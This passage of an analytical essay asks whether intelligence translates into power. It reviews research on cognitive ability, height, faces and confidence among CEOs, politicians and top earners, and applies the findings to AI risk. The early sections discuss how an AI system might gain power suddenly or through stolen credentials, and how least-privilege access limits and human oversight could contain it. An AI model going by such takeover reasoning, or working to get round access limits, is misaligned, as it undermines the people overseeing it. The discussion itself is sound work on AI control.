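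The author does not think that intelligence determines how fast power grows, because people with assets find it much easier to get more. As a first approximation, power grows in proportion to the power someone already has:

growth in power per year = k × current power

Here k is the rate of growth. If a newcomer and an established group have the same k, the newcomer never catches up. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that the newcomer starts with a thousandth of the group's power and doubles it every year, while the group takes ten years to double its own. The newcomer would catch up after about 11 years. The equation doesn't show whether greater intelligence could raise k by that much, or for how long. The established group would also have those 11 years to notice and respond.

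The author suspects that a sufficiently intelligent system could skip this slow growth and gain power suddenly, for example by inventing a technology that let it ignore human institutions. But the author is not sure that any individual has managed such a jump since humans began to allocate resources through privileges. Humans could overpower chimpanzees without having to get past a system of privileges, because humans had not yet created one.

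World leaders hold many keys, and the author thinks this may lead them to underestimate what intelligence could do without any. People in the AI safety movement are often self-taught outsiders and may overestimate it. Some locks are software, which an AI system could attack directly, but the comparison is weaker when the lock is people's willingness to obey, because they can withdraw it. A system that stole a general's password could send orders, but the soldiers might stop following them once they learned who had sent them.

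### Limiting power instead of intelligence

If power depends on keys, people could control an AI system by limiting which keys it gets, even if they could not limit its intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, discussed in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They think talk of "superintelligence" has confused the debate, and they replace intelligence with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is broader than power over people and would include Jesty's use of cowpox.

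Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful by using tools, and that AI is another tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people aided by AI, so they think an AI system should be compared with a team of trained people who have their own software. This comparison resembles Bostrom's standard of outdoing the rest of civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI.

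*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes a system's capability from its practical influence. A model that only produces text has fewer ways to act directly than one with access to tools and infrastructure, although it can still have a large effect if people or software act on what it writes. A less capable system can have more influence than a more capable one if it has a critical job.

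Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to safety. They favour established rules such as least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs for its task, over relying on a model's good judgement. This approach has an advantage over LeCun's proposal because it could work even if developers did not know a system's exact goals. Restricting access fails if the system can get more by itself or if people give it too much.

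People may have strong reasons to delegate decisions to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a human must approve every decision, the human tends to become a rubber stamp or the company loses to a competitor that uses a less safe method. They reply that many forms of oversight lie between constant approval and none. Kapoor has also argued, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield real-world power. That is true of how a system first gets access, but thousands of separate companies can each make a sensible choice to delegate a little more, and the total may be more than anyone would have chosen.

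Unlike most participants in the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that experiments can test. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes both predictions. If the predictions failed, AI systems would have an advantage in two skills that matter much more in politics than coding does, though they would still need access and opportunities to use those skills.

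### Questions of fact that divide the two sides

Neither side disputes that intelligence and power are different things, or that a clever agent with no resources can lose. They disagree about the following questions:

- **Ability among people:** How much does cognitive ability help people who try to gain power, and does the benefit stop at some level?
- **Other traits:** Do height, confidence, sex and race count for more than ability, and would any of their effects carry over to a machine?
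- **Motive:** Does a wish for power require drives like those of social animals, or would planning towards almost any goal produce it?
- **Design:** Can developers give a system the goals of a loyal member of staff, and can they tell whether they have succeeded?
- **Transfer of skills:** Does training in coding and science also make a system better at strategy and persuasion?
- **Predictability of people:** How far can greater intelligence overcome friction, or does human behaviour stay too hard to predict?
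- **Access:** How much money, authority and control of computers could a system get without people's consent, and could they take it back?
- **Competition:** Will companies and governments keep limits on their systems when rivals gain by removing them?

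## Whether cognitive ability predicts who gains power

The question about ability among people is the easiest of these to study. Armies and employers have tested millions of people, and public records show what jobs many of them later held and how much they earned. But nobody has a test of power itself, so researchers use stand-ins, such as colleagues' ratings of a leader, a high office or a large salary, and each captures only part of it.

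### Leaders and their colleagues

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined results from 151 separate samples of people. They found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction.

Range restriction occurs when a sample leaves out part of the population. People who already hold a skilled job usually needed some ability to get it, so a sample of them contains few low scorers. Similarly, height may be a poor predictor of which professional basketball players are best, because nearly all of them are tall, but it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Therefore, 0.27 is the better estimate of the relationship between ability and leadership across the whole population, while 0.21 is closer to what an employer would see among its staff.

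Judge and colleagues concluded that the relation was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. Part of the correlation may also come from how people judge leaders. It was stronger when researchers relied on impressions of someone's intelligence than when they used a written test, perhaps because people assume that whoever is in charge must be clever. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, cite a correlation of only 0.17 from the same analysis between tested intelligence and outcomes such as how effective others think a leader is.

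The relation also depended on how stressed and how directive the leader was. This fits cognitive resource theory, which holds that stress keeps leaders from using their intelligence, and that a leader's intelligence helps a group mainly when the leader tells the members what to do.

Some personality traits, notably extraversion, predict leadership better than intelligence does. Two years earlier, Judge, Bono, Ilies and Gerhardt had combined studies of personality in a similar way. They found correlations with leadership of 0.31 for extraversion, 0.28 for conscientiousness, 0.24 for openness to experience and only 0.08 for agreeableness. Neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low moods, had a correlation of -0.24. These figures are not corrected for range restriction, so the comparable figure for intelligence is 0.21. Intelligence therefore predicts leadership about as well as openness or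 neuroticism does.

Extraversion may help explain why the best students often end up working for someone else. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024), a paper on the economics of personality, reports that extraverts do worse than others in education but better in the labour market, while conscientious people do better in both. It connects the pattern for extraverts with the stereotypes of awkward "nerds" and outgoing "jocks". Schools reward many of the same abilities that intelligence tests measure, so people who form their idea of intelligence at school may overlook other traits that help someone rise.

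Leading a team is a modest form of power, though, and someone whom colleagues rate highly may never rise further. Studying people in high office requires much larger samples because so few people hold it.

### Swedish chief executives

Sweden has unusually good data. Military service was compulsory there for decades, and the military spent two days examining nearly every man at age 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men were chief executive officers (CEOs) at some point in those years.

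Each man had taken four tests, of inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed him and gave a higher mark if he seemed independent, outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable, and willing to take responsibility and initiative. Economists call these traits noncognitive ability. The military recorded each man's height as well.

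The men took the tests before their careers began, so running a company cannot have raised their scores. But a prosperous family could have helped them both score well and advance in their careers.

CEOs of small companies had scored about half a standard deviation above average in both cognitive and noncognitive ability. CEOs of large companies, with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), had scored even higher. The table compares the median large-company CEO with the male population.

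| Trait at age 18 | Men who scored below the median large-company CEO |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |

For the combined score, Adams and colleagues weighted each trait by how well it predicted becoming a CEO. Noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

The median CEO of a large Swedish company would score about 114 on an IQ scale, and fewer than one in five of these CEOs were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. On average, they had slightly lower cognitive ability than physicians, lawyers and engineers, and higher noncognitive ability. The Swedish data therefore support LeCun's remark that leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, although the average difference is small.

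Ability still made a large difference to a man's chances. Half of the large-company CEOs came from the top 17% in cognitive ability, so men in that group were about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. Half also came from the top 5% on the three traits combined, and men in that group were about 19 times as likely as other men to get the job.

Even a man with a better combination of traits than the median large-company CEO was very unlikely to become one. Figures from Adams and colleagues imply that more than 60,000 men had such a combination, but there were only about 145 large-company CEOs. About one in 900 of those men ran a large company during the seven years studied.

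Lack of interest probably does not explain why so many men with better traits than the median large-company CEO never held such a job. A gifted doctor may not want to run a bank, so Adams and colleagues looked only at men who had chosen a career in management. Among those with better traits than the median large-company CEO, there were more than 100 times as many lower-level managers as large-company CEOs, and about 25 times as many heads of smaller companies. Some of these men may have disliked the pressure and publicity of a top job, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

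There were so few jobs that most good candidates would have missed out under any method of selection. The traits of the men who did become CEOs are stronger evidence that other things matter. If companies had chosen solely on these three traits, all 145 large-company CEOs would have come from about the top 0.01% of men, but half came from outside the top 5%.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, because nearly a third of large-company CEOs scored below the top quarter of men. Strength in another trait could apparently make up for an unremarkable score. Connections, experience and luck may also have helped.

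CEOs who ran a family company that they had founded or inherited had scored about half an SD lower in cognitive ability than CEOs of companies that were not family-owned. An heir competes with only a few relatives, and a founder does not need a board's approval to start a company. Founders scored at most 0.1 SDs higher than heirs. If Adams and colleagues had studied only professional managers, they would have overestimated how much ability matters for gaining power in business.

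Among male CEOs, the three traits explained about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% of the variation in pay. CEOs of large companies differed from other people much more in pay than in any ability the military had measured. They earned about 12 times as much as other people, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits.

### Elected politicians

A company's board appoints its CEO, whereas politicians have to win over party members and voters. Ernesto Dal Bó and co-authors used the same kind of Swedish military data in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) and found that local and national politicians were, on average, clearly more able than the people they represented. This remained true when they compared politicians with others from the same family, so a privileged upbringing cannot be the whole explanation. Politicians also came from a wide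 range of social backgrounds.

This counts against the view that democratic politics does not reward cognitive ability. It does not show that the ablest politicians rise highest, and Sweden may not be typical. Swedish parties draw up lists of candidates, so party members can judge colleagues they know well. Elections might reward different traits in a country where candidates reach voters mainly through television.

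Like the data on CEOs, these data also cover only men who reported for military service. They cannot show how much ability helped Swedish women, who may have needed more of it to reach the same office.

### The highest earners

Salaries measure power less directly than office does, but official records cover almost everyone's salary, so researchers can compare people at the very top with those just below. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 men in Sweden with their later wages. Better-paid men generally had higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, however, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them.

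According to Keuschnigg's university, Linköping (2023), the top 1% earned twice as much as those in the top 2 to 3% but had no advantage in cognitive ability. Prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

The University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out that the research measured only cognitive skills and covered only men in Sweden. A blogger, washparkprophet (2023), noted that the top 1% of the sample was only about 590 men, and that some men in the sample might not have reached their peak earnings yet.

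Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, then looked for the same levelling off in Finland, which also tested most young men for military service. In a preliminary note, Terviö (2023), *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, he measured the earnings of several hundred thousand men between the ages of 35 and 45. Below the top tenth of earners, his graph looked remarkably similar to the Swedish one. But in Finland average ability kept rising all the way up:

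| Position in earnings | Average percentile in the cognitive test |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th |
| 90th percentile | 68th |
| Top 1% | 80th |

In Sweden, the share of men with a military test score in the highest of nine bands fell steeply among the top 3% of earners. About 29% of the top 1% scored in that band.

A steady relation between ability and earnings, in which ability matters no more near the top than elsewhere, would produce nearly the same numbers as the Finnish table. On a bell curve, the 80th and 90th percentiles are fairly close together, while the top 1% are much further out. If ability and earnings both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.4 (a figure chosen for illustration), the average test percentiles in the three rows would be about 60, 65 and 78. The table is good evidence that the relation does not level off, but much weaker evidence that extra ability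 brings larger rewards at the top.

Terviö later published a fuller study, *Steeper at the Top*, with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, covering over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners in both countries scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and hardly any of them had very low scores. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) released a replication package, *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

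The two groups of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that the highest earners are well above average in ability, but that millions of other people are just as able. They disagree about whether the very highest earners are more able than people who are merely well paid.

No one has convincingly explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö considered several possibilities, including that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for rich people, and that some future high earners in Sweden may have made little effort in the test. He found neither obviously right, because each would have to affect the results of the top tenth of earners but no one else's.

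Another blogger's post, persistentruminator's *IQ & Income*, suggests that the difference comes from the stage of men's careers. The Swedish study included wages from early in men's working lives, and its graphs seem to show ability still rising with pay among men who had worked for 20 years. But Terviö says he chose ages 35 to 45 because Keuschnigg and colleagues had used them too, which weakens this explanation. Until someone analyses both countries' data in the same way, the larger samples and the agreement between Finland and Norway make a continued rise somewhat more likely than a plateau.

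Even a real plateau would not prove that ability stops helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of people at each level of pay, but learning how much extra ability helps requires calculating the average pay of people at each level of ability. When Terviö did this for Finland, earnings rose across the whole range of ability, and slightly more steeply among the highest scorers.

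Wages can also be a poor measure of power. A trader may earn far more than the minister who regulates the bank, yet have no authority over anyone. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that pay in finance had risen greatly over several decades without any improvement in the talent of its workers.

Wages also leave out ownership, which often brings more control than a salary does. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that cognitive ability predicted Swedish men's income from capital almost three times as well as it predicted their earnings from work. A substantial difference remained after they accounted for inheritance and family background. Studies of wages may therefore understate how much ability helps people acquire assets. Capital income is also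 an imperfect measure of power, since someone can live on dividends without having a say in any company.

### Whether a leader can be too intelligent

High ability may help people up to a point and then get in their way. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of this kind, which Antonakis and colleagues explain in detail. He started with a group whose intelligence follows a bell curve and asked how many members a potential leader could influence.

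If only problem-solving ability mattered, more intelligence would always help a leader, but each further standard deviation would help less than the last because it would put the leader ahead of fewer additional people.

Simonton then added two complications. People may not understand a leader who is much more intelligent than they are, so he counted as likely followers only those within one SD below the leader. And members who are more intelligent than the leader may criticise the leader's ideas and become rivals, so he subtracted them. If F(z) is the share of the group whose intelligence is less than z SDs above average, a leader at z has

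net influence = (F(z) − F(z − 1)) − (1 − F(z))

The first bracket contains the people who can follow the leader, and the second contains the critics. On a scale where the group's average IQ is 100 and the SD is 15, the results are:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | -16% |
| 109 | 38% | 27% | 11% |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
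| 127 | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| 136 | 7% | 1% | 6% |

The best position is where a little more intelligence would lose as many followers as it silenced critics, which is at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above the group's average. If the average member of a parliament has an IQ of 115, its ideal leader would have an IQ of about 133. The ideal gap is smaller in a group that mainly wants emotional support, and larger in one that mainly wants a task done.

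The theory makes an exact prediction from rough assumptions. One is that a very intelligent leader cannot simplify a message without seeming condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others, but good teachers and popular science writers regularly do so. Another is that comprehension stops at one SD, when it actually fades gradually. If either assumption is wrong, the peak could be higher, or there could be no peak.

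Simonton tested his theory with Antonakis and House on middle managers at multinational companies. Subordinates, peers and bosses anonymously rated the leadership of 379 managers, 171 of whom had taken a 12-minute intelligence test. Since office staff have an average IQ of about 106, the researchers expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of 124.

The researchers found a peak at an IQ of about 120, close to their prediction. Managers' ratings for setting out a vision, planning strategy and helping others do their work rose with intelligence up to that point and fell beyond it. The pattern appeared in eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders. The researchers had also predicted that managers far from the ideal IQ would score highest on ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, but found no such effect.

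The evidence for the decline at the highest IQs is thin. The managers had an average IQ of about 111, and the distribution of their scores suggests that only about a dozen of the 171 had an IQ above 128. A few unpopular people could have caused the decline. The study also measured other people's opinions of the managers rather than the managers' power, and an unpopular boss can still be powerful.

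In their much larger study of Swedish CEOs, Adams and colleagues checked whether very high intelligence might be a handicap by splitting the highest scorers into groups that each contained about 1% of the population. Pay kept rising with cognitive ability in a nearly straight line. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) reached a similar conclusion about life in general in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They followed 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies and found no point beyond which higher ability stopped being useful or did harm.

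These results do not quite contradict Simonton, because they concern salaries, health and education rather than followers' approval. Antonakis and colleagues quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". They also mention research finding that the most intellectually brilliant American presidents performed best in office but had won election by the narrowest margins.

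There have been too few presidents to settle the matter, but it is plausible that very high ability helps someone use power well more than it helps them win votes. A leader appointed by a small board has to impress only a few people. If those people are highly able themselves, Simonton's theory would put the ideal IQ much higher. The theory is most likely to matter where many ordinary people choose the leader directly.

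### Why the most powerful are rarely the most intelligent

In the imaginary city described earlier, a moderate correlation was enough to explain why the smartest people seldom rule. That correlation was invented, but we can repeat the exercise with a real estimate, the 0.27 reported by Judge and colleagues.

Suppose that ability and power both follow a bell curve. The most powerful person in a million is about 4.75 SDs above average in power. That person's expected ability is

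expected ability = r × power = 0.27 × 4.75 = 1.28 SDs

or an IQ of about 119. The most intelligent person in the same million would have an IQ of about 171. Even if the correlation were 0.5, which is higher than any single trait reaches in the studies above, the expected IQ of the most powerful person would be only about 136.

| Correlation | Expected IQ of the most powerful person | Range with about two-thirds probability | Chance of an IQ below 100 |
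|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 119 | 105 to 134 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 123 to 149 | 0.3% |

The reason is that moderately able people are so numerous. About 100,000 people in a million have an IQ above 119, and only a handful have one near 170. Each of that handful has a better chance of reaching the top than a typical person with an IQ of 120. But the larger group is far more likely to include someone who combines good ability with the other things that power requires, such as ambition, charm and the right family background.

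With a correlation of 0.27, the most intelligent person in a population of one million, who is about 4.75 SDs above average in ability, can still expect to be 1.28 SDs above average in power. That is more power than about 90% of people have, but about 100,000 people would have more. A brilliant physicist with a comfortable job, a respected name and no say in government fits this result well.

The Swedish CEOs provide a rough test of the calculation. If running a large company puts a man among the 145 most powerful in 1.3 million, the median man in that group is nearly 3.9 SDs above average in power. His cognitive ability is about 0.95 SDs above average. Dividing 0.95 by 3.9 gives a correlation of about 0.25, very close to Judge and colleagues' estimate from different data. The same calculation with all three traits combined gives about 0.43.

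The test is crude, since some of the most powerful men in Sweden were politicians or owners who never ran a large company. It also assumes that power follows a bell curve, although real power is much less evenly spread. This matters less than it might seem, because the calculation depends on people's rank, not on how much more power the top person has than the next.

For the most powerful person in a million to have an expected IQ of 160, the correlation between IQ and power would have to be about 0.84. The correlations in these studies are all far lower, so the most intelligent human is unlikely to rule the others. But ability is still of some use, since the Swedish CEOs and politicians score well above average.

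## Height, appearance and displays of confidence

Cognitive ability explains only a small part of who gains power, so other traits must account for much of the rest. Voters can notice some of these traits, such as height and apparent confidence, long before they can judge how much a candidate knows. Researchers have studied how much such status cues help people rise, and why.

### How a visible trait can bring power

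If tall people hold more power than short people, the reason might be that their size helps them win fights and makes their threats more credible. Observers might instead take height as a sign of competence and defer to tall people who are no better than anyone else. Or height might have no effect. If good food and health in childhood make people both taller and more able, tall people would rise because of their ability alone.

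Size brings a direct advantage in some small societies. Zeng and colleagues describe research among the Tsimane of Bolivia in which physically formidable men were more likely to win fights and get their way in disputes. Other people did not respect these men more, so they probably yielded because the men could hurt them.

People rarely win arguments in an office or a parliament by force, so what observers infer from size probably matters more there. Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, separates traits that make someone a better leader, such as intelligence and some personality traits, from traits that only seem to. Height, weight, age, sex, race and facial appearance are in the second group, and can help someone get the job because observers associate them with leadership. He cites the ship's captain in Plato's *Republic*, who is taller and stronger than the rest of the crew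 but is a little deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation.

Age may mislead people in the same way. Older people usually have more work experience (the correlation is 0.84), and employers assume that experience makes people better leaders. Antonakis cites research that found no relation between leadership ability and either age or experience, yet the median age in a sample of more than 10,000 chief executives of large public companies was 57. This is weak evidence of bias, though, because reaching the top of a large company takes decades even without a preference for older people.

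When people treat an irrelevant trait such as height as a sign of ability, it can begin to affect ability. Taller people tend to have higher self-esteem, perhaps because others have always treated them as important, and this confidence may make them more persuasive. If colleagues promote someone merely for being tall, the promotion could make that person a better leader.

### Height and high office

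Timothy Judge and Daniel Cable (2004) combined the results of earlier studies of height and careers. According to Antonakis, they found that height had a correlation of 0.24 with emerging as a leader, 0.26 with income, and 0.18 with performance.

The best-known evidence about height and power comes from American presidential elections. One writer claimed that the taller candidate won 80% of them between 1904 and 1980, and another that the taller candidate won every one between 1900 and 1968. These claims contradict each other, because if the taller candidate had won all 17 elections from 1904 to 1968, that alone would be 85% of the 20 held from 1904 to 1980.

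Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2012), in *Tall claims?*, point out that writers on height and US presidential elections seldom explain why they chose particular years. With enough freedom to choose the years, almost any trait will seem to help candidates win. Stulp and colleagues quote a humorous example in which the candidate with the longer surname won the popular vote in 20 of the 22 elections from 1876 to 1960.

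Their own analysis covered the 45 of 56 elections up to 2008 in which they could tell who was taller. The taller candidate won 26, or 58%. To see what luck alone would produce, they had a computer pick all 45 winners at random 10,000 times. Taller candidates won 26 or more elections in about 11% of the runs, so their real record could easily be luck.

Height was more closely related to the popular vote. Taller candidates won it in 28 of 42 elections, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. The taller a president was compared with his main opponent, the larger his share of their combined vote tended to be (r = 0.39). All four presidents in the data who took office after losing the popular vote were shorter than the opponent who had won it. (Donald Trump broke this pattern in 2016, when he lost the popular vote to Hillary Clinton.)

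Height may matter most before candidates reach the presidential election. US presidents were on average 7.2 cm taller than white men born around the same time, and only seven of the 43 were shorter than average. But the losing candidates were also about 7 cm taller than average. Stulp and colleagues suggest that tall men had already done better in the contests for lower posts, such as governor or senator, which would be another case of range restriction. Family background probably explains some of the 7 cm, because well-educated and prosperous people tend to be taller.

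The advantage of height seems to have grown over time. William McKinley, elected in 1896, was the last president of below-average height. Television may be responsible, since it lets voters see the candidates side by side. However, the trend is only borderline statistically significant, and Stulp and colleagues tested so many relationships that a few would look like real effects by chance.

Beliefs about status can also affect beliefs about height. Before the 1960 election, 68% of people planning to vote for John F. Kennedy thought he was taller than Richard Nixon, compared with 47% of those planning to vote for Nixon. After Nixon had left office in disgrace, people guessed that Jimmy Carter was taller than Nixon, although Nixon was more than 5 cm taller. Research that relies on people's impressions of leaders' heights will therefore exaggerate the importance of height. Stulp and colleagues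 avoided this problem by using recorded heights.

Height may also bias experts' judgments of how well presidents performed. In five surveys, mostly of historians and political scientists, taller presidents received higher ratings for greatness. The correlation between a president's height and average score across the five surveys was 0.33. Taller presidents scored better on leadership and communication but no better on moral authority. They may have communicated better, or the experts may have been impressed by their height, as other people are.

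### Why taller people earn more

Economists have tried to separate the possible causes by studying wages, for which they have far more data than for elections. Persico, Postlewaite and Silverman (2004), in *The Effect of Adolescent Experience on Labor Market Outcomes*, found that each extra inch of height was associated with 2.2% higher wages among white men in Britain and 1.8% among white men in the United States. The median wage of the tallest quarter was more than 13% higher than that of the shortest quarter.

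Persico and colleagues then used the fact that boys grow at different times. Some who are short at 16 become tall men, while others grow early and stop. Among men of the same adult height, those who had been taller at 16 earned more. Once the researchers took height at 16 into account, adult height made almost no difference to wages, and neither did height at 7 or 11. This is the opposite of what we would expect if employers simply preferred tall workers, because employers can see an applicant's adult height but not his height at 16.

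They concluded that tall teenagers acquire something that lasts into adulthood. In the American data, tall boys were more likely to join sports teams and school clubs, and this accounted for about half of the later difference in wages between tall and short boys. Teams and clubs might teach a boy to get on with people and to think well of himself.

The American data are less reliable on this point than the British. Doctors measured the British children, whereas the Americans reported their own heights, and 15% of them reported a lower height in 1985 than in 1981. Many of the Americans had also nearly finished growing when they first reported their heights. The evidence about teams and clubs shares these weaknesses because it comes from the American data.

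Case and Paxson (2008), in *Stature and Status*, offer a simpler explanation, that taller people earn more because they have higher cognitive ability. They found that taller children do better in cognitive tests, and that the test scores explain a large part of the wage difference. They also explain the finding about height at 16. Children with higher scores have their growth spurt earlier, so a boy who is tall at 16 is more likely to have high cognitive ability. On this view, joining the basketball team would not itself raise his later earnings.

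Persico and colleagues had already allowed for intelligence, health and family resources, and they report that the advantage of tall teenagers shrank very little. The disagreement may come partly from the tests. A short test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for its results removes only part of the effect of ability, and the rest can look like an effect of height. Better tests, or more of them, would remove more of it.

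Schick and Steckel, in *Height as a Proxy for Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, argue that both explanations are partly right. Childhood nutrition affects how tall people become and how their minds and social skills develop. In British data, taller children had higher average scores for both cognitive and noncognitive ability. When taller workers earn more, employers may therefore be paying for their intelligence and social skills rather than their height.

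Much of the difference in pay between taller and shorter people arises before salary negotiations. In *Making Sense of the Labor Market Height Premium*, Case, Paxson and Islam found that each additional inch of height was associated with 1.5% higher wages in Britain, for both men and women. Education explained half of this difference, and taller people's entry into higher-status occupations and industries explained half of the rest. About a quarter remains for other causes, including any favouritism by bosses. The share explained by education could also reflect earlier favouritism by teachers and admissions officers.

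Cognitive ability is a less convincing explanation of why tall people lead. Antonakis describes the relation between height and intelligence as very weak, and says that it seems to be getting weaker. Suppose that the correlation is 0.2, which may be generous, and that height helps people lead only because it goes with intelligence. Using the correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership that Judge, Colbert and Ilies reported, the correlation between height and leadership would then be

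0.2 × 0.27 = 0.05

Judge and Cable found a correlation of 0.24, more than four times as large. Health, energy and confidence could account for some of the rest, but people's reactions to height probably account for some of it too.

Studies suggest that tall people make a better impression, especially if they are men. In *The height leadership advantage in men and women* (2013), observers saw tall men as more leader-like because they thought them more dominant, healthier and more intelligent. For women, the effect was smaller and only perceived intelligence explained it. *'Big' men* found that followers considered taller male leaders more charismatic, but found no such relation for female leaders.

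Weight is also associated with social position. According to the magazine Money, research in the British Medical Journal on more than 120,000 people in the United Kingdom found that short and heavy people had lower socioeconomic status. The link with height was stronger among men, and the link between weight and earnings was stronger among women.

### Faces

Candidates often stand behind podiums or appear on television only from the neck up, so voters may see little of their bodies. Re et al. (2013) note that people can judge height from a picture of a face, so a candidate might look tall, and gain from it, even when nobody can see how tall he is.

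The best-known research on politicians' faces is by Alexander Todorov and colleagues (2005). As Antonakis describes it, they showed people photographs of the winner and runner-up in races for the United States Congress and asked how competent each looked. The participants recognised neither candidate, yet the one who looked more competent had won in about 70% of the races, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the margin of victory. Participants did equally well when they saw the faces for only one second. Attractiveness did not predict who won.

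Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas (2009) repeated the experiment with adults and children, using an election in another country. The children played a game based on the *Odyssey*, then picked which of two politicians they would want to captain their boat from Troy to Ithaca. Their choices predicted the results about as well as the adults' did. Since the children knew nothing about the candidates' policies or records, Antonakis concludes that adult voters use the same irrelevant information.

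That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that faces predict election results, but something else could affect both a candidate's appearance and the result. A strong party may recruit polished candidates for the seats it expects to win, or a well-funded candidate may hire a better photographer. The experiments also compared faces only with election results, so they cannot show whether competent-looking politicians are as competent as they look.

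Predicting 70% of races is also a modest result. A coin toss would get 50% right, and betting on every incumbent seeking re-election to the House of Representatives usually gets more than 90% right. Many seats are so safe for one party that a candidate's appearance could not change the outcome. If faces do affect votes, they probably matter most in close races and among people who know little else about the candidates. Antonakis similarly expects appearance to matter more when leaders are distant from their followers, as national politicians are from most voters.

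### Confidence, voice and posture

People can do little about their height or the shape of their face, but they can choose how to speak and stand. Zeng and colleagues associate dominance with behaviours such as taking up space, tilting the head down, talking over others and exaggerating one's own contribution. People with prestige are more likely to stand upright with the head tilted up, smile, praise others and invite criticism.

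A deep voice works more like a threat than like a sign of expertise. Listeners rate people with lower voices as more dominant, and they take a drop in pitch during a conversation as a sign that the speaker means to gain rank by intimidation. Prestige is associated with a higher pitch. Men also adjust their pitch according to whether they think they are physically dominant over a rival, so a man's deep voice may be partly a result of his position and partly a cause.

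Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) found that people working in groups rated assertive members as more competent than their performance warranted. AI systems can use an assertive manner too because, unlike height, it doesn't require a body.

A listener with no other information will be right more often by believing the more confident speaker, because people who know an answer usually sound surer than people who are guessing. Confidence is a less reliable guide when people can sound certain without facing consequences if they are wrong. A consultant, for example, may have moved on to another client before anyone finds out whether the advice was good.

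Even when group members get to know one another, forceful people can keep their influence for a while. Zeng and colleagues describe a study of more than 350 business students who worked closely in teams of five or six for a month. Students whose teammates rated them as dominant at the start had more influence at the end, and their influence had grown over the month. A month is a short time, though, and the researchers measured influence by asking the same teammates. The students had also been assigned to their teams, so they could not easily get away from someone domineering.

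Cheng and colleagues (2013) asked groups of strangers to imagine that they had crash-landed on the moon and to rank pieces of equipment by usefulness. Each person made a ranking alone before the group agreed on one, so the researchers could measure influence by how closely the group's ranking matched each person's own, rather than relying only on opinions. Dominance and prestige were unrelated, but both the people whom others feared and the people whom others respected had more influence on the result. Someone therefore does not need to convince others of their expertise to control a group's decision, at least in a short meeting with people they will not have to see again.

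### Height compared with intelligence

Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. Among ordinary leaders, the two relations are about equally strong. Height has a correlation of 0.24 with emerging as a leader, and Judge, Colbert and Ilies reported correlations of 0.21 and 0.27 for intelligence. Antonakis cites higher figures for intelligence: 0.50 from a 1986 reanalysis of older studies of who emerges as a leader, and 0.33 from studies that used written intelligence tests and objective measures of how effective leaders were.

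These figures come from different samples, and researchers corrected them differently, so it is better to compare height and intelligence in the same people. The Swedish military measured both in men who later ran large companies. The following results come from dividing the median chief executive's score on each trait by his approximate position in power, as in the earlier rough calculation for cognitive ability.

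| Trait at age 18 | Median large-company CEO, in SDs above the average man | Implied correlation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Noncognitive ability | 1.41 | 0.36 |

In the best data available on business, cognitive ability predicted who would run a large company better than height did, which contradicts Patel's suggestion. Noncognitive ability, which includes being outgoing and willing to take the initiative, was a better predictor than either. This is consistent with his broader point that other traits matter more than the kind of intelligence that tests measure.

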